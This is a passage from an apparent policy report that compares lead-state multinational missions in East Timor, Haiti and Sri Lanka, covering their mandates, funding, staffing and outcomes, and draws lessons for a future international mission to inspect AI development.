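Published troop totals differ mostly because they come from different dates. The earliest figures here are from Annan's report of 4 October, carried by ReliefWeb. The force's third report, circulated by the United Nations (1999), and an Inter Press Service news story cover the situation three weeks later. Blaxland and Prictor give the force's size at full strength.

| Date | Troops | Countries | Source |
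|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 1999 | 8,000 expected | 14 | ReliefWeb |
| 25 October 1999 | About 8,000 in East Timor | 16 | United Nations |
| Late October 1999 | More than 7,000 | 16 | Inter Press Service |
| Full strength | More than 11,000 | 22 | Blaxland |
| Full strength | 11,500 | Not given | Prictor |

Australia's contribution peaked at 5,500 personnel, roughly half the force, and was the country's largest single deployment since the Second World War. Australia had never before led so large a multinational force, according to The Cove's *Born of Fire and Ash*, an army reading-list entry for the official history.

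The United States sent few people. On 29 September its defence secretary put the number assigned directly to INTERFET at about 260. They provided what Australia lacked or had too little of, including long-range transport, communications and intelligence. Clinton told Congress on 8 October that American forces would provide helicopter transport and search and rescue, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security. A US cruiser, the *Mobile Bay*, used one of the most capable radar systems available to monitor the air and sea around the island. These units came under Australian control, which kept the command unified, according to *Can East Timor Be a Blueprint for Burden Sharing?* (Dickens 2002). Howard had hoped for American ground troops and was somewhat disappointed.

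Other countries limited their contributions. The Philippines sent engineers and medics and called them a humanitarian task force. South Korea offered a battalion early, which helped persuade others to join, but its government did not want casualties, so Cosgrove gave the battalion a sector in the far east, away from the border. Malaysia announced a major commitment but sent only about 30 staff officers. As a result, Australian, New Zealand and British units took the western border, where the militias were crossing. Lead states should expect this, because they have to do the jobs their partners turn down.

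### Why Australia, and on what terms

For two decades Australian governments had supported Indonesia's annexation of East Timor because they thought good relations with Jakarta were essential to Australia's security. Australia reversed this policy in 1999 for several reasons. It regarded stability on its northern sea approaches as a core interest, and East Timor was close enough for it to supply a force by sea and air. Dickens doubts that Australia could have reached a place more than a few hundred miles away. Many Australians also felt guilty because East Timorese had helped Australian soldiers against the Japanese in the Second World War, and the Australian government had then acquiesced in the invasion of 1975. When the killings reached the news, the public demanded action. Cotton adds that the government gained electorally by breaking with its predecessor's policy, although how much this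 influenced ministers is disputed.

Australia also had troops to send. It had raised the readiness of its forces before the vote and had a mobile headquarters, but it had no plan for a mission like INTERFET. Its planners had prepared to join an orderly UN operation or to evacuate foreigners in a collapse. INTERFET grew out of the evacuation plan, with more combat power and much more logistics. Cotton calls the failure to plan for peacekeeping a significant oversight.

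Australia had few rivals to lead the force. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the regional bloc, had no mechanism for dealing with the crisis, and its foreign ministers at first refused to put East Timor on the agenda in Auckland. Malaysia called for an Asian leader but did not readily offer forces. Canada argued in October that the Council could have authorised a UN-commanded operation from the start, and that the reasons for delaying one were "purely political". The timing makes this hard to accept. INTERFET's first troops landed five days after the Council's vote (the Kenyan-led mission in Haiti would take almost nine months). The UN force that replaced INTERFET was authorised on 25 October, and its commander arrived 92 days later. The UN was presumably in less of a hurry because Australian troops already held the territory, but it probably could not have deployed within a week.

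According to Dickens, Australia would not deploy without Indonesia's agreement and also had to persuade the UN to grant a Chapter VII mandate. He thinks Australia's position on the ground would have been tenuous without the mandate. Australia also needed American backing, and its alliance with the United States let officials arrange military support within two days. Prictor considers American diplomacy more important than the American ships, and credits that diplomacy with encouraging Indonesia to cooperate and discouraging it from interfering, covertly or otherwise.

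The three requirements supported each other. American and financial pressure helped to secure Indonesia's consent, and once Indonesia had asked for a force, no permanent member had much reason to veto one. China voted in favour and later sent personnel to the UN mission. Dickens warns against generalising from this case because, in his view, no outside state's vital interests were at stake. For most governments the main consideration was their relationship with Indonesia. A dispute over frontier AI would involve the vital interests of at least two permanent members of the Council.

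### The price of leading

The operation stretched Australian logistics "to breaking point", in Cotton's words. Some contingents arrived with almost no supplies, despite having agreed to bring the basics. Australia had designed its supply system for its own units, but now had to feed and equip other countries' troops. It also had to record what each contingent used, because reimbursement depended on those records. One contingent claimed compensation from Australia for a late delivery. The Australian National Audit Office's later audit included a section on managing a coalition, headed "lack of doctrine". Dickens reports that leading the force was exhausting and took up much of Australia's political and defence capacity into early 2000.

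Few of the force's casualties came from fighting, but it had some narrow escapes. Two Indonesian submarines shadowed its supply ships and left only after INTERFET confronted the Indonesian navy with the evidence. The Australian War Memorial's *Dr Craig Stockings* reports that Stockings, the official historian, argues that the lack of preparation and leadership could have been disastrous. Cotton also stresses that the coalition was never tested in real combat. Casualties might have led governments to restrict or withdraw their troops, so INTERFET's cohesion is weak evidence of how a similar coalition would behave under fire.

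The damage to relations with Indonesia lasted longer. Indonesian media ran stories of Australian arrogance and brutality, and papers elsewhere in South-East Asia repeated some of them. The subject was still delicate two decades later. Dobell (2023) reports in *Fire, ash and official secrecy* that writing the official history involved a "difficult" encounter with government departments, partly because of Canberra's relationship with Jakarta.

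Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, complained the loudest about Australian dominance. Cotton reports that he accused Australia of using the force to split and weaken Indonesia. Several other governments in the region also opposed Australian leadership, according to Prictor. They had some grounds for unease, since the headquarters was in effect Australian and other contingents had no representatives in it. Cosgrove's deputy, however, was a Thai general, Songkitti, whom he knew from staff college in Britain. Australian officers who spoke the relevant languages accompanied every regional contingent, as Cosgrove recalled in evidence quoted by the Parliament of Australia's *Working with participating countries*. He believed that the mission would have failed without its members' goodwill, which he attributed to years of joint training. An AI lead state would also need to have trained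 with its partners before an emergency, which is a reason for national AI institutes to run joint exercises now.

In return, Australia got a calmer neighbour and a reputation in Washington as an ally that could run a regional operation. The strain also exposed weaknesses, and in 2000 the government committed to a decade of higher defence spending.

### Leaving

The UN's peacekeeping chief said in a briefing on 6 October that both the Australians and his own staff wanted a quick handover (United Nations, 1999). On 25 October the Security Council created the UN Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET) under resolution 1272. UNTAET had full legislative and executive authority over the territory, including the courts, which INTERFET had lacked. It could have up to 8,950 troops, 200 military observers and 1,640 police.

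In its October report, INTERFET asked for the commander of the UN force that would replace it to arrive early. It asked again in December, when the United States, Britain and Canada were preparing to withdraw some of their forces. The UN appointed Lieutenant General Jaime de los Santos of the Philippines on 30 December, and he reached East Timor on 25 January 2000. INTERFET had written much of the handover plan before he arrived, and it began transferring territory a week later, starting in the quiet east. When its last elements withdrew on 23 February, the UN force's headquarters had 75 of its planned 200 staff. Those 75 had never worked together and lacked basic equipment.

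The handover from INTERFET to the UN force, UNTAET, worked partly because many of the same people stayed. Australia, New Zealand and others kept troops in the force, and an Australian general became its deputy commander. But UNTAET lost access to much of the Australian intelligence that INTERFET had used. When militias crossed the border again in mid-2000, two peacekeepers died, and the UN's hired aircraft were inadequate. Australia sent helicopters and kept them under its own control.

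Under UN command, Australia fared worse financially than it did in influence. Australia and the UN did not finalise a reimbursement agreement until August 2001. The agreed sum covered about a fifth of what the Department of Defence estimated it had spent on its UNTAET contingent. By October 2001, the UN had paid less than half the amount due for the first year.

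## The Kenyan-led mission in Haiti, 2023–2026

Kenya led a police mission in Haiti, about 12,000 kilometres from Nairobi, from June 2024 to April 2026. It had no interest there comparable to Australia's in East Timor, where Australia led a force partly because it wanted stability close to home. Other governments, above all the United States, were supposed to pay for the Haiti mission. The organisers of an AI mission might consider the same arrangement if they wanted a leader with no AI industry of its own.

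### A year to find a leader

Haiti's gangs had grown more powerful since President Jovenel Moïse was assassinated in 2021, according to The Independent's *UN criticizes Haiti for lack of progress on a political transition*. On 6 October 2022, Haiti's Council of Ministers asked for a specialised international force to help the police fight them.

The United States supported the request but did not want to command the force. It had occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934 and sent troops again in 1994 and 2004. American officials hoped Canada would lead. In March 2023 General Wayne Eyre, Canada's most senior officer, said he was worried his forces lacked the capacity. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau argued that earlier interventions had not brought Haiti lasting stability. Brazil, which had supplied the military commanders for a UN operation in Haiti from 2004 to 2017, did not volunteer either. That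 operation had left bitter memories because UN peacekeepers brought cholera to the country in 2010, causing an outbreak that killed almost 10,000 people.

On 29 July 2023, almost ten months after the appeal, Kenya said it would "positively consider" leading a mission and offered 1,000 police officers. Several Caribbean countries also promised personnel. The Security Council authorised the mission on 2 October. The American representative told the meeting that it had taken "one full year" to get that far, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Multinational Security Support Mission for Haiti* (2023).

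### A mandate without a budget

Resolution 2699 created the Multinational Security Support (MSS) mission. Tractatenblad's *Handvest van de Verenigde Naties* (2023), an issue of the Dutch treaty gazette, reproduces the text. The resolution's first paragraph authorises willing states to form a mission "with a lead country" for 12 months, with a review after nine. The preamble welcomes Kenya's offer to lead, but the first paragraph does not name the lead country.

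The mission was to support the Haitian National Police, mainly by planning and carrying out joint operations with them and by helping to guard places such as the airport, ports, hospitals and main road junctions. It could arrest and detain people only as an urgent, temporary and exceptional measure, in coordination with the police, and had to inform the Council when it did. As in East Timor, the mission had both the host government's consent and Chapter VII authority to use force. The resolution also requires proper treatment of wastewater because of the cholera outbreak.

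The mission was not a UN operation and was not under UN command. Participating states and donors were to cover its whole cost voluntarily, whereas UN peacekeeping is funded by compulsory contributions from member states. A government could therefore vote for the mission without giving it anything. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted in favour. The American representative called the arrangement "a new way of preserving global peace and security", according to the meeting's verbatim record (UN Security Council, 2023).

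China and Russia abstained. Russia complained that nobody had answered its requests for details, including a withdrawal strategy. China doubted that outside support could have a lasting effect while Haiti lacked a legitimate and effective government. Haiti's prime minister, Ariel Henry, had not been elected, and he lost power before the first Kenyan officer arrived.

### What Kenya stood to gain

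Kenyan ministers presented the offer as solidarity with people of African descent. Kenya also received material rewards. In September 2023 the United States pledged $100 million for the mission and signed a five-year defence agreement with Kenya. It raised the pledge to $300 million in March 2024. President William Ruto made a state visit to Washington in May, and in June the United States named Kenya a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to obtain American military equipment. It is hard to say how much of this was a reward for going to Haiti, because Kenya was already a close American partner against terrorism in East Africa.

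Kenya also did not want to pay for the mission first and claim the money back later. Kithure Kindiki, then its interior minister, told members of parliament in November 2023 that the officers would not leave until the funding was available. This was a sensible condition, given Australia's experience with UN reimbursement after East Timor. The United States supplied armoured vehicles and flew in materials and contractors for the mission's base on military aircraft. But part of the American money needed approval from Congress, where senior Republicans held it up for months.

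### The High Court

Ekuru Aukot, a Kenyan opposition politician, challenged the deployment in Kenya's High Court within days of the Security Council vote. The court suspended the deployment. Parliament approved it in November, but on 26 January 2024 Judge Chacha Mwita ruled that it would be unconstitutional. He found that Kenya's National Security Council, which had approved the deployment, could send soldiers abroad but not police. The law allowed the government to send police only to a country that had a reciprocal agreement with Kenya, and Haiti had none.

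The Security Council's resolution made the mission lawful under international law, but a Kenyan official still needed authority under Kenyan law to send police officers to Haiti.

Henry flew to Nairobi, and the two governments signed an agreement on 1 March. While he was away, Haiti's gangs launched coordinated attacks that closed the main airport and left him unable to return. He announced that he would resign, and Kenya paused the deployment until Haiti had a new government. Aukot went back to court in May, arguing among other things that Henry had lacked the authority to sign, but the first 400 officers landed on 25 June.

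That landing came 267 days after the Council's vote. The court case and the search for an agreement took up at most 151 of those days. In the 116 days after the agreement, Haiti replaced its government and contractors finished the base. The ruling probably delayed the mission less than it first appears, since neither the money nor the base would have been ready in January.

An AI mission could face a similar court challenge. If a government sent staff from its AI security institute to question a foreign company's engineers or copy its logs, someone could contest its legal authority to do so. A prospective lead state would do well to settle this in legislation beforehand and keep a draft agreement ready for host states to sign.

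### Half the people, two-thirds of the money

The plan called for 2,500 officers, but only about half that number ever deployed, according to an AFP report carried in Modern Ghana's *Kenyan police leave Haiti after unsuccessful security mission*. Russia's representative told the Security Council that the mission had not reached even half of its planned capacity. Kenya sent 800 of its promised 1,000 officers, according to Africanews' *Last Kenyan officers leave Haiti as new international security initiative begins* (2026). Kenya's own figure is 730, according to Radio Generation's *CS Murkomen in Haiti to oversee final withdrawal* (2026).

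On either count, Kenya supplied at least 73% of what it had promised. The other countries were meant to fill about 1,500 places, but even if the whole mission reached 1,250, they filled only about a third of those places. The lead state was therefore not the main reason for the shortage.

The mission was also short of money. Africanews reports that it received about two-thirds of its projected $600 million budget, or roughly $400 million. As a result, it lacked equipment and intelligence capabilities. Part of the money went through a voluntary UN trust fund, and the rest came directly from governments, often as equipment and services. In February 2025 the new American administration froze $13.3 million that its predecessor had committed to the trust fund. The sum was small compared with what the United States had already spent, but Kenya could not make the Americans pay it.

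By September 2025 the main powers were blaming each other in public. China's delegate said that "a certain country" had solemnly promised sustained funding and then forgotten, while owing $800 million in peacekeeping dues. The American representative said that the mission had failed for want of "true burden-sharing". The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025) records both statements. The two complaints are compatible, because the United States was by far the largest donor, and a mission that depended so heavily on one donor was bound to suffer when that donor's priorities changed. France, which had voted for the mission, put its contribution since 2023 at a little over $12 million.

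### What changed in Haiti

The evidence on results is mostly discouraging. In January 2026, the UN's envoy to Haiti told the Security Council that homicides had risen by nearly 20% in 2025, the mission's first full year. He also said that sustained pressure on the gangs had reopened some roads and restored the state's presence in parts of Port-au-Prince and the Artibonite region (United Nations, *‘No Time to Waste’, Security Council Speakers Stress*, 2026). The Independent reported that month that gangs held 90% of Port-au-Prince, the capital. By the time the Kenyans left, violence had displaced about 1.5 million Haitians.

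The United States credited the mission with preventing the complete collapse of the Haitian state, and Murkomen said that it had protected vital installations even at less than full strength. Nobody can test the first claim properly. The head of the Haitian police gave the second some independent support by complaining that the Kenyans' departure had left gaps in areas that joint operations had stabilised. The failure also had causes outside the mission's control. The gangs were getting more military-grade weapons from abroad, and because the mandate was to support the police, its usefulness depended on how effective the police were.

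Three Kenyan officers died during the mission, and many others were injured or fell ill badly enough to need treatment abroad. By September 2025 the Dominican Republic had received 42 medical flights, involving 38 Kenyan officers and two Salvadorans, according to In Terris' *La speranza di una tappa del Papa ad Haiti* (2026).

Some members of the mission also faced allegations of sexual exploitation and abuse. Africanews reports that some of the allegations were well founded and that victims received help, but that Kenya denied any wrongdoing. Murkomen said investigations had dealt with the accusations against Kenyan officers. Resolution 2699 left participating states to investigate misconduct and punish offenders, so Kenya was largely responsible for judging its own people. In an AI mission, the most likely form of misconduct would be an investigator taking a company's secrets home. That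 would need a different rule, because the investigator's own government might benefit from the theft.

The last Kenyan contingent landed in Nairobi on 28 April 2026, after 22 months (Makong, 2026, *Final Kenyan Police Contingent Returns Home as Haiti Mission Concludes*). The mission drew harsh criticism outside Kenya. In October the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, held an event titled *Lessons from Kenya's Failed Peacekeeping Mission in Haiti* (2026).

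### A force with a board instead of a lead state

In late 2024 the United States tried to turn the mission into a regular UN peacekeeping operation, which would have made its funding compulsory. China and Russia resisted. In February 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed as a compromise that the UN fund and run the supply system while a multinational force outside UN command did the fighting. The UN Security Council adopted a version of this on 30 September 2025, with 12 votes in favour and China, Russia and Pakistan abstaining. *Resolution 2793 (2025)* (2025) authorised states to turn the Kenyan-led mission into a Gang Suppression Force (GSF) for an initial 12 months.

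The new force may have up to 5,500 soldiers and police and 50 civilians. The Kenyan-led mission supported the Haitian police, but the GSF may attack gangs on its own to "neutralize, isolate, and deter" them. Denmark's representative warned that the Council very seldom authorises a force to "neutralize" opponents. Arrest and detention remain exceptional measures.

Kenya led the original mission, but several governments and officials share the lead state's job in the force that replaced it. A Standing Group of Partners gives strategic direction, takes political decisions and raises money. Its seven founding members are the Bahamas, Canada, El Salvador, Guatemala, Jamaica, Kenya and the United States. The group also chooses a Special Representative, who represents the force politically and draws up its rules on the use of force, and a Force Commander, who makes daily operational decisions. Sharing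 the job should make the force less vulnerable to the withdrawal of any one state, but it also means that no single government's reputation is at stake if too few troops arrive.

The other big change is that a UN Support Office in Haiti provides food, fuel, housing, medical care, transport and aircraft. It also reimburses countries at standard UN rates for the equipment they bring, including weapons. The Council did not include personnel costs, which voluntary contributions still have to cover. Relying on those contributions was one of the weaknesses of the Kenyan-led mission.

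Setting up the new force's legal status was also slow. Haiti and the GSF signed an agreement confirming its legal personality only in July 2026, more than nine months after the resolution, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026). Legal personality lets an organisation sign contracts or make claims in its own name. A mission under a lead state can usually rely on that state's legal personality instead.

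### Late 2026

The force was supposed to reach full strength between April and October 2026, according to Diario Libre's *La ONU prolonga por seis meses la fuerza antipandillas en Haití* (2026). By late November it had about 40% of its planned uniformed personnel, based on the count in Infobae's *El Salvador refuerza su presencia en la ofensiva contra las bandas* (2026).

| Date | Mission | Planned | Deployed | Source |
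|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 – April 2026 | Kenyan-led mission | 2,500 | About half at most | Modern Ghana |
| Late April 2026 | Gang Suppression Force | 5,500 | 400 newly arrived from Chad | Modern Ghana |
| July 2026 | Gang Suppression Force | 5,500 | Fewer than 1,000 | Diario Libre |
| Late November 2026 | Gang Suppression Force | 5,500 | 2,181 | Infobae |

In July the force's Special Representative, Jack Christofides, told the Security Council that the force had a command structure and a first base but was still at an early stage, according to ABC Color's *La ONU renueva seis meses el mandato de la fuerza* (2026). In August the United States asked participating countries to send their troops faster and other governments to pay into the UN trust fund (ABC Color, *EE.UU. pide en la ONU más tropas y recursos*, 2026). On 29 September the Council extended the mandate for six months, to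 31 March 2027, with the same three abstentions. The American delegation said that the force existed and was "starting to work", according to Infobae's *El Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU prorrogó seis meses la misión* (2026).

Kenya no longer has personnel in Haiti's multinational force. The troops and police come from Bangladesh, Chad, El Salvador, Guatemala, Jamaica, Mongolia and Sri Lanka, according to Diario Libre's *Un miembro de la fuerza multinacional herido y un pandillero muerto* (2026). As a founding member of the Standing Group, Kenya may still have a say in the force's direction.

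There are weak signs of progress. The UN counted at least 3,050 deaths from the violence in the first half of 2026 and at least 4,217 by the end of September, so the third quarter was less deadly than the average of the first two. Police and the GSF widened their offensive in November, and the police said they had killed at least 54 suspected gang members in one district over two days. The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026) found no independent count and notes that nearly every reported result comes from the forces. The Council had asked the Special Representative for measures of success and a timetable, but the force still reports on its own work, as the force in East Timor did.

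### Money in place of a national stake

The Haitian case offers some support for the idea that money can replace a direct interest in the crisis. Governments much closer to Haiti, with far more capable forces, had refused to lead the mission, and Kenya would almost certainly not have gone without the prospect of American money. It then sent most of the officers it had promised and stayed for 22 months, despite deaths, shortages and a change of administration in Washington.

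The argument against relying on payment is that it did not attract enough other people. This may not have been a fair test, because the promised money never fully arrived. But the GSF has had a more secure supply system and guaranteed reimbursement for equipment, and it was still 3,300 people short more than a year after its authorisation. Some of that shortfall may be because salaries depend on voluntary funding. The danger probably matters too, since a government that sends police to fight gangs must be able to explain casualties at home.

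El Salvador's response to an attack on its soldiers shows that a country with a direct stake in a mission may act quickly, but may also pursue its own aims rather than the mission's. On 18 October 2026 gunmen ambushed four Salvadoran soldiers of the GSF on the edge of Port-au-Prince, and the four disappeared. By the end of the month President Nayib Bukele had sent more than 2,000 additional soldiers, nearly as many as the entire multinational force had gathered in a year. Their first purpose was to find the missing soldiers, and the reports count them separately from the GSF. In November an accidental explosion at a Salvadoran camp killed three soldiers.

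Kenya's funding also depended on the United States' concern about migration and disorder close to its shores, and the US commitment changed with domestic politics. Paying another country to lead therefore did not remove the need for a state that cared about the outcome. That state was the United States, which could reduce its support without withdrawing any officers.

An AI mission of thirty specialists working for two months would cost a tiny fraction of $600 million and involve little physical danger, so a modest fund might be enough to persuade a disinterested state to lead it. But the obvious donors are the United States, China and the large AI companies, and the mission might have to investigate any of them. If they paid in instalments, they could stop when the findings became embarrassing, so they would have to pay the full cost into an independent account before the team started work.

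## The Norwegian-led ceasefire monitors in Sri Lanka, 2002–2008

Norway led a mission of unarmed ceasefire monitors in Sri Lanka from 2002 to 2008. It had no Security Council mandate, unlike the armed missions that Australia led in East Timor and Kenya led in Haiti. The monitors were there because the government and a rebel army had agreed to a ceasefire and wanted outsiders to observe it. An early monitoring mission between two AI rivals would probably depend on the same kind of agreement.

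The rebels were the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), or Tamil Tigers, who had fought since 1983 for a separate state in the north and east. The war had reached a stalemate by the end of 2001, and Ranil Wickremesinghe had just become prime minister after campaigning for peace. Norwegian diplomats negotiated a text with each side separately, and the ceasefire began on 23 February 2002, according to Dawn's *Sri Lankan govt, Tamil Tigers sign ceasefire accord* (2002).

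*Pawns of Peace* (Sørbø, Goodhand and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation commissioned by Norway's aid agency, Norad, is the fullest account of what followed. Its team had full access to the Norwegian foreign ministry's archives but could not interview the Sri Lankan government of the day or the LTTE's senior leaders, who were dead. *The Norwegian Study* (Groundviews, 2011), a Sri Lankan critique, calls the evaluation useful but "analytically flawed at its very core".

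### A mandate from the two parties

Article 3 of the *Agreement on a Ceasefire* (2002) between the Government of Sri Lanka and the LTTE gave the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission its mandate to enquire into any violation of the agreement. Norway appointed the head of mission, subject to both parties' acceptance, and the head had the final say on what the agreement meant. All staff had to come from the Nordic countries. The parties promised the monitors immediate access to any place where someone alleged a violation, and took responsibility for their safety. The agreement set out no consequences for a party that broke it or refused the monitors entry.

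This weakness was deliberate, because the government, the LTTE and India (the regional power) would accept only a small, unarmed mission. They also wanted it to be entirely Norwegian and objected to members of the European Union. Norway did not want to be the only mediator and the only monitor, so it persuaded them to accept Iceland and then Denmark, Finland and Sweden. The last three were EU members, which became a serious problem four years later.

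Norway and Sri Lanka settled the monitors' legal status quickly by attaching the mission to a development cooperation agreement from 1986 (Tamilnation, *Status of Mission Agreement on the Establishment of Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission*, 2002). They signed the status agreement on 18 March 2002, eleven days after the main group of monitors arrived. The monitors received diplomats' immunities, and their offices counted as part of the Norwegian embassy. The LTTE was not a party to the agreement but promised in writing to follow it. Haiti's Gang Suppression Force needed more than nine months to settle its legal status, so a lead state that already has a suitable treaty with the host state has an advantage.

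Norway and the other contributing states paid for almost everything. Some monitors told Sørbø and colleagues that they knew of no other mission where money was never a significant constraint. Finding qualified people was harder. Høegh-Guldberg (2023) recalls in *Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission (SLMM)* that on 5 June 2002 the Danish foreign ministry offered a retired lieutenant colonel, aged 65, a six-month post building and running the headquarters operations room, starting on 20 June. He accepted the next day. Most monitors had only a week's training after they arrived. The mission had at most 60 monitors, with never more than 45 in the field.

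### From complaint to ruling

By 8 April 2002 the mission had offices in six northern and eastern districts and a liaison office in Kilinochchi, the LTTE's administrative centre. If a mother told a district office that the LTTE had taken her fifteen-year-old son as a recruit, the monitors would record the complaint, interview her and ask the local LTTE commander about the boy.

The case could then go to the district's monitoring committee, which had two members chosen by the government, two by the LTTE, and a foreign monitor as chair. (The idea came from a short-lived truce in 1995, the text of which is in PA-X (1995), a database of peace agreements.) The committee would first try to solve the problem, in this case by getting the boy released. It would also consider whether the LTTE had violated the ceasefire. Formally, the committees were only advisory, but Sørbø and colleagues report that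 they ruled on violations and that the Nordic monitors became involved when members could not agree. The mission communicated with the parties through each side's peace secretariat and reported to the Norwegian government. It could criticise the offender but could not punish it.

The monitors were most effective when they could settle a dispute on the spot. In 2003 government troops surrounded a group of LTTE fighters north of the port of Trincomalee, in an area that both sides claimed. The fighters threatened suicide, the army threatened to attack, and the LTTE threatened to send reinforcements. Monitors drove to the scene, negotiated an end to the standoff and took the fighters away. Chandrika Kumaratunga, who was Sri Lanka's president until 2005 and had often criticized the mission, later said that a peace process would have been difficult without such a mission.

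The following totals cover the mission's operations from April 2002 to January 2008.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints | 13,026 |
| Complaints ruled to be violations | 4,173 |
| Violations by the LTTE | 3,827 (92%) |
| of which child recruitment | 1,743 |
| Violations by the government | 346 (8%) |

The totals counted an air strike and the recruitment of one child as one violation each, so they do not show that the LTTE did eleven times as much harm as the government. The mission stopped publishing its figures in 2006 because it considered them misleading. In briefing slides from around May of that year, the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission (2017) reported 454 killings since January, a far better indication of how badly the ceasefire was failing.

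The figures also excluded anything the agreement permitted or the monitors could not see. The government bought aircraft, tanks and artillery during the ceasefire, but none of this counted as a violation because the agreement did not restrict rearmament. The monitors rarely patrolled at night, had no radar, and observed the LTTE's main stronghold from an office in government territory. Recorded violations fell in 2007, although the war had resumed, because the parties often no longer filed complaints. The mission later stopped recording and ruling on individual events.

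AI monitors could easily produce similar statistics if they counted a late report and a secret training run as one breach each. They would do better to grade breaches by seriousness and publish a list of the sites they could not visit.

### Why both sides accepted Norway

In the late 1990s Kumaratunga asked the LTTE which outside mediators it would accept. It named five countries, including Britain and Canada. She chose Norway because the others might have had stronger interests and more leverage. The LTTE wanted a state rather than a charity or a private mediator, and Norway was willing to talk to the group. Norway was also rich and far away, and it had no colonial past. India consented after its foreign secretary asked the Norwegians whether they were patient.

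Norway had its own reasons to take part. Peace diplomacy had become a trademark of its foreign policy, supported by the main parties, and it gave Norwegian ministers access to much more powerful governments. Jan Petersen, who became foreign minister in October 2001, doubted at first whether Norway should stay involved in Sri Lanka. He changed his mind when he found that American officials were more interested in talking to him about Sri Lanka than about Norway's own neighbourhood. The harm to Norway was mostly to its reputation. Sri Lankan newspapers regularly accused it of favouring the LTTE, and protesters burned effigies of its envoy.

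### Mediator and judge

Norway ran the peace talks, appointed the person who ruled on violations, and was also a large aid donor. The objection to this arrangement is that a mediator has to keep both sides talking even after one of them has done something terrible, while the person ruling on violations has to say publicly who did it.

Some early critics feared Norway would have too much power. An annotated copy of the agreement in Pravada's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) warned that Norway would draw lines between government and LTTE territory, like the one dividing Kashmir. Kumaratunga made a similar complaint. But the agreement only told the mission to "assist the Parties" in drawing lines, and the parties never fixed them on a map. This vagueness helped cause standoffs like the one near Trincomalee.

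The evidence on bias is mixed. The monitors ruled against the LTTE 3,827 times, which makes it unlikely that they were protecting it to save the talks. Sørbø and colleagues think that some monitors sympathised with the LTTE but that the ceasefire's terms ended up favouring the government. Norway's dual role as mediator and leader of the monitoring mission seems to have damaged its use of the findings more than the monitors' impartiality. Monitors complained that the Norwegian foreign ministry did little with their detailed reports, and the mediators rarely spoke out against LTTE violations. In October 2003, the Sri Lankan press wrongly attributed a report of 23 child recruitments to the mission. The Norwegian envoy, Erik Solheim, told the head of mission, Haukland, that the mission could handle the media better, and Haukland was disappointed that Solheim had not defended him.

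The mission also had no board above it. Representatives of the five Nordic governments met twice a year, but those meetings had no clear status. When the agreement was vague, as it was about the sea, the head of mission had to improvise.

One improvisation let a suspected LTTE supply ship escape. The navy had agreed to alert the mission before intercepting such ships. When it reported one, the monitors asked the LTTE whether the ship was theirs. The LTTE said no, and the ship turned round and disappeared. The navy and Kumaratunga were furious, and another head of mission, Tryggve Tellefsen, had to leave the country in October 2003. AI monitors would make the same mistake if they asked a government about a suspicious data centre before anyone had secured the evidence there.

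Kumaratunga's hostility began earlier, when Wickremesinghe kept her out of the ceasefire negotiations, although she was commander-in-chief. The military leadership had no real part in them either. Norway went along with this because it feared that including her would wreck the deal. The mission therefore had the consent of the prime minister but not of the person who commanded the army. An AI agreement signed by a foreign ministry would similarly achieve little if the security agencies that guard the data centres had not consented to it.

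### The EU's terrorist list

On 30 May 2006 the EU listed the LTTE as a terrorist organisation. The assassination of Sri Lanka's foreign minister in 2005 had hardened European opinion, and several governments were worried about LTTE extortion among Tamils in their countries. Ulf Henricsson, the retired Swedish general who headed the mission, had argued against the listing in a memo in April. He also asked whether monitors from EU countries would still be able to work with the LTTE.

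The LTTE first gave the monitors security guarantees, then set a deadline for those from EU countries to leave. Denmark, Finland and Sweden withdrew their monitors, and the mission lost Henricsson and most of his staff. He had started with 59 monitors, about 40 of them on duty at any one time, and had been asking for up to 40 more people. Iceland sent a few extra people but had no armed forces to draw on. Norway asked Switzerland for help without success and chose not to fill all the vacancies itself, partly to show the LTTE the consequences of its decision.

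The mission could no longer follow most incidents, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the listing. The Sea Tigers, the LTTE's naval force, had already fired on a navy vessel with monitors on board. Large-scale fighting resumed in late July, and even a full team could not have worked safely during it. The government was also blocking access. In early August, 17 local employees of a French aid organisation were executed in the town of Muthur, and the authorities did not let the monitors investigate. The mission still ruled that government forces were responsible, but a ruling made without access to the scene is much easier for the accused party to reject.

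A lead state can't stop other governments from taking sides, but it can choose contributors with this risk in mind. Suppose monitors from EU countries were counting chips in China when the EU imposed sanctions on a Chinese AI company. China could demand that they leave, and the mission might lose half its staff in a month. The lead state would need trained replacements from non-EU countries whom China had accepted in advance.

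### A ceasefire on paper

The ceasefire agreement required a party that wanted to leave to give Norway 14 days' notice, compared with 72 hours under the 1995 ceasefire. Himal Southasian's *Contours of a ceasefire draft* had expected the longer period to give the monitors time to look into grievances and prevent a collapse. When the war resumed, the two sides fought for about 17 months without either giving notice.

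In December 2006 Norway offered to withdraw the mission. The government and the LTTE both asked it to stay, and even to add monitors. The government said a channel to the LTTE might still be useful. Some monitors saw good reasons to remain, because civilians in the north and east valued having someone to complain to and another stalemate might have revived the talks. Others thought the mission had become pointless. Sørbø and colleagues conclude that it gave both sides diplomatic cover, and that Norway should probably have left earlier.

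On 2 January 2008 the government announced that it was withdrawing from the ceasefire. The decision met a central demand of the JVP, a left-wing nationalist party whose abstention had helped the government pass its budget, according to Lanka Business Online's *It was drafted during different circumstances*. The monitors left. None of them had died, though several had had narrow escapes. The army defeated the LTTE in May 2009.

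Norway's monitors could only complain to the party that had refused them, whereas inspectors with Security Council backing can report a refusal to a body with the power to respond. The Norwegian-led mission's mandate also did not say when the monitors should give up. A mandate for AI monitors could set that point in advance, for instance by suspending the mission automatically if a party kept it out of an agreed site for 30 days. Either party could then end the monitoring by denying access, but the other would know within a month that it had stopped.

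## Weapons inspectors in Iraq and Syria and the states behind them

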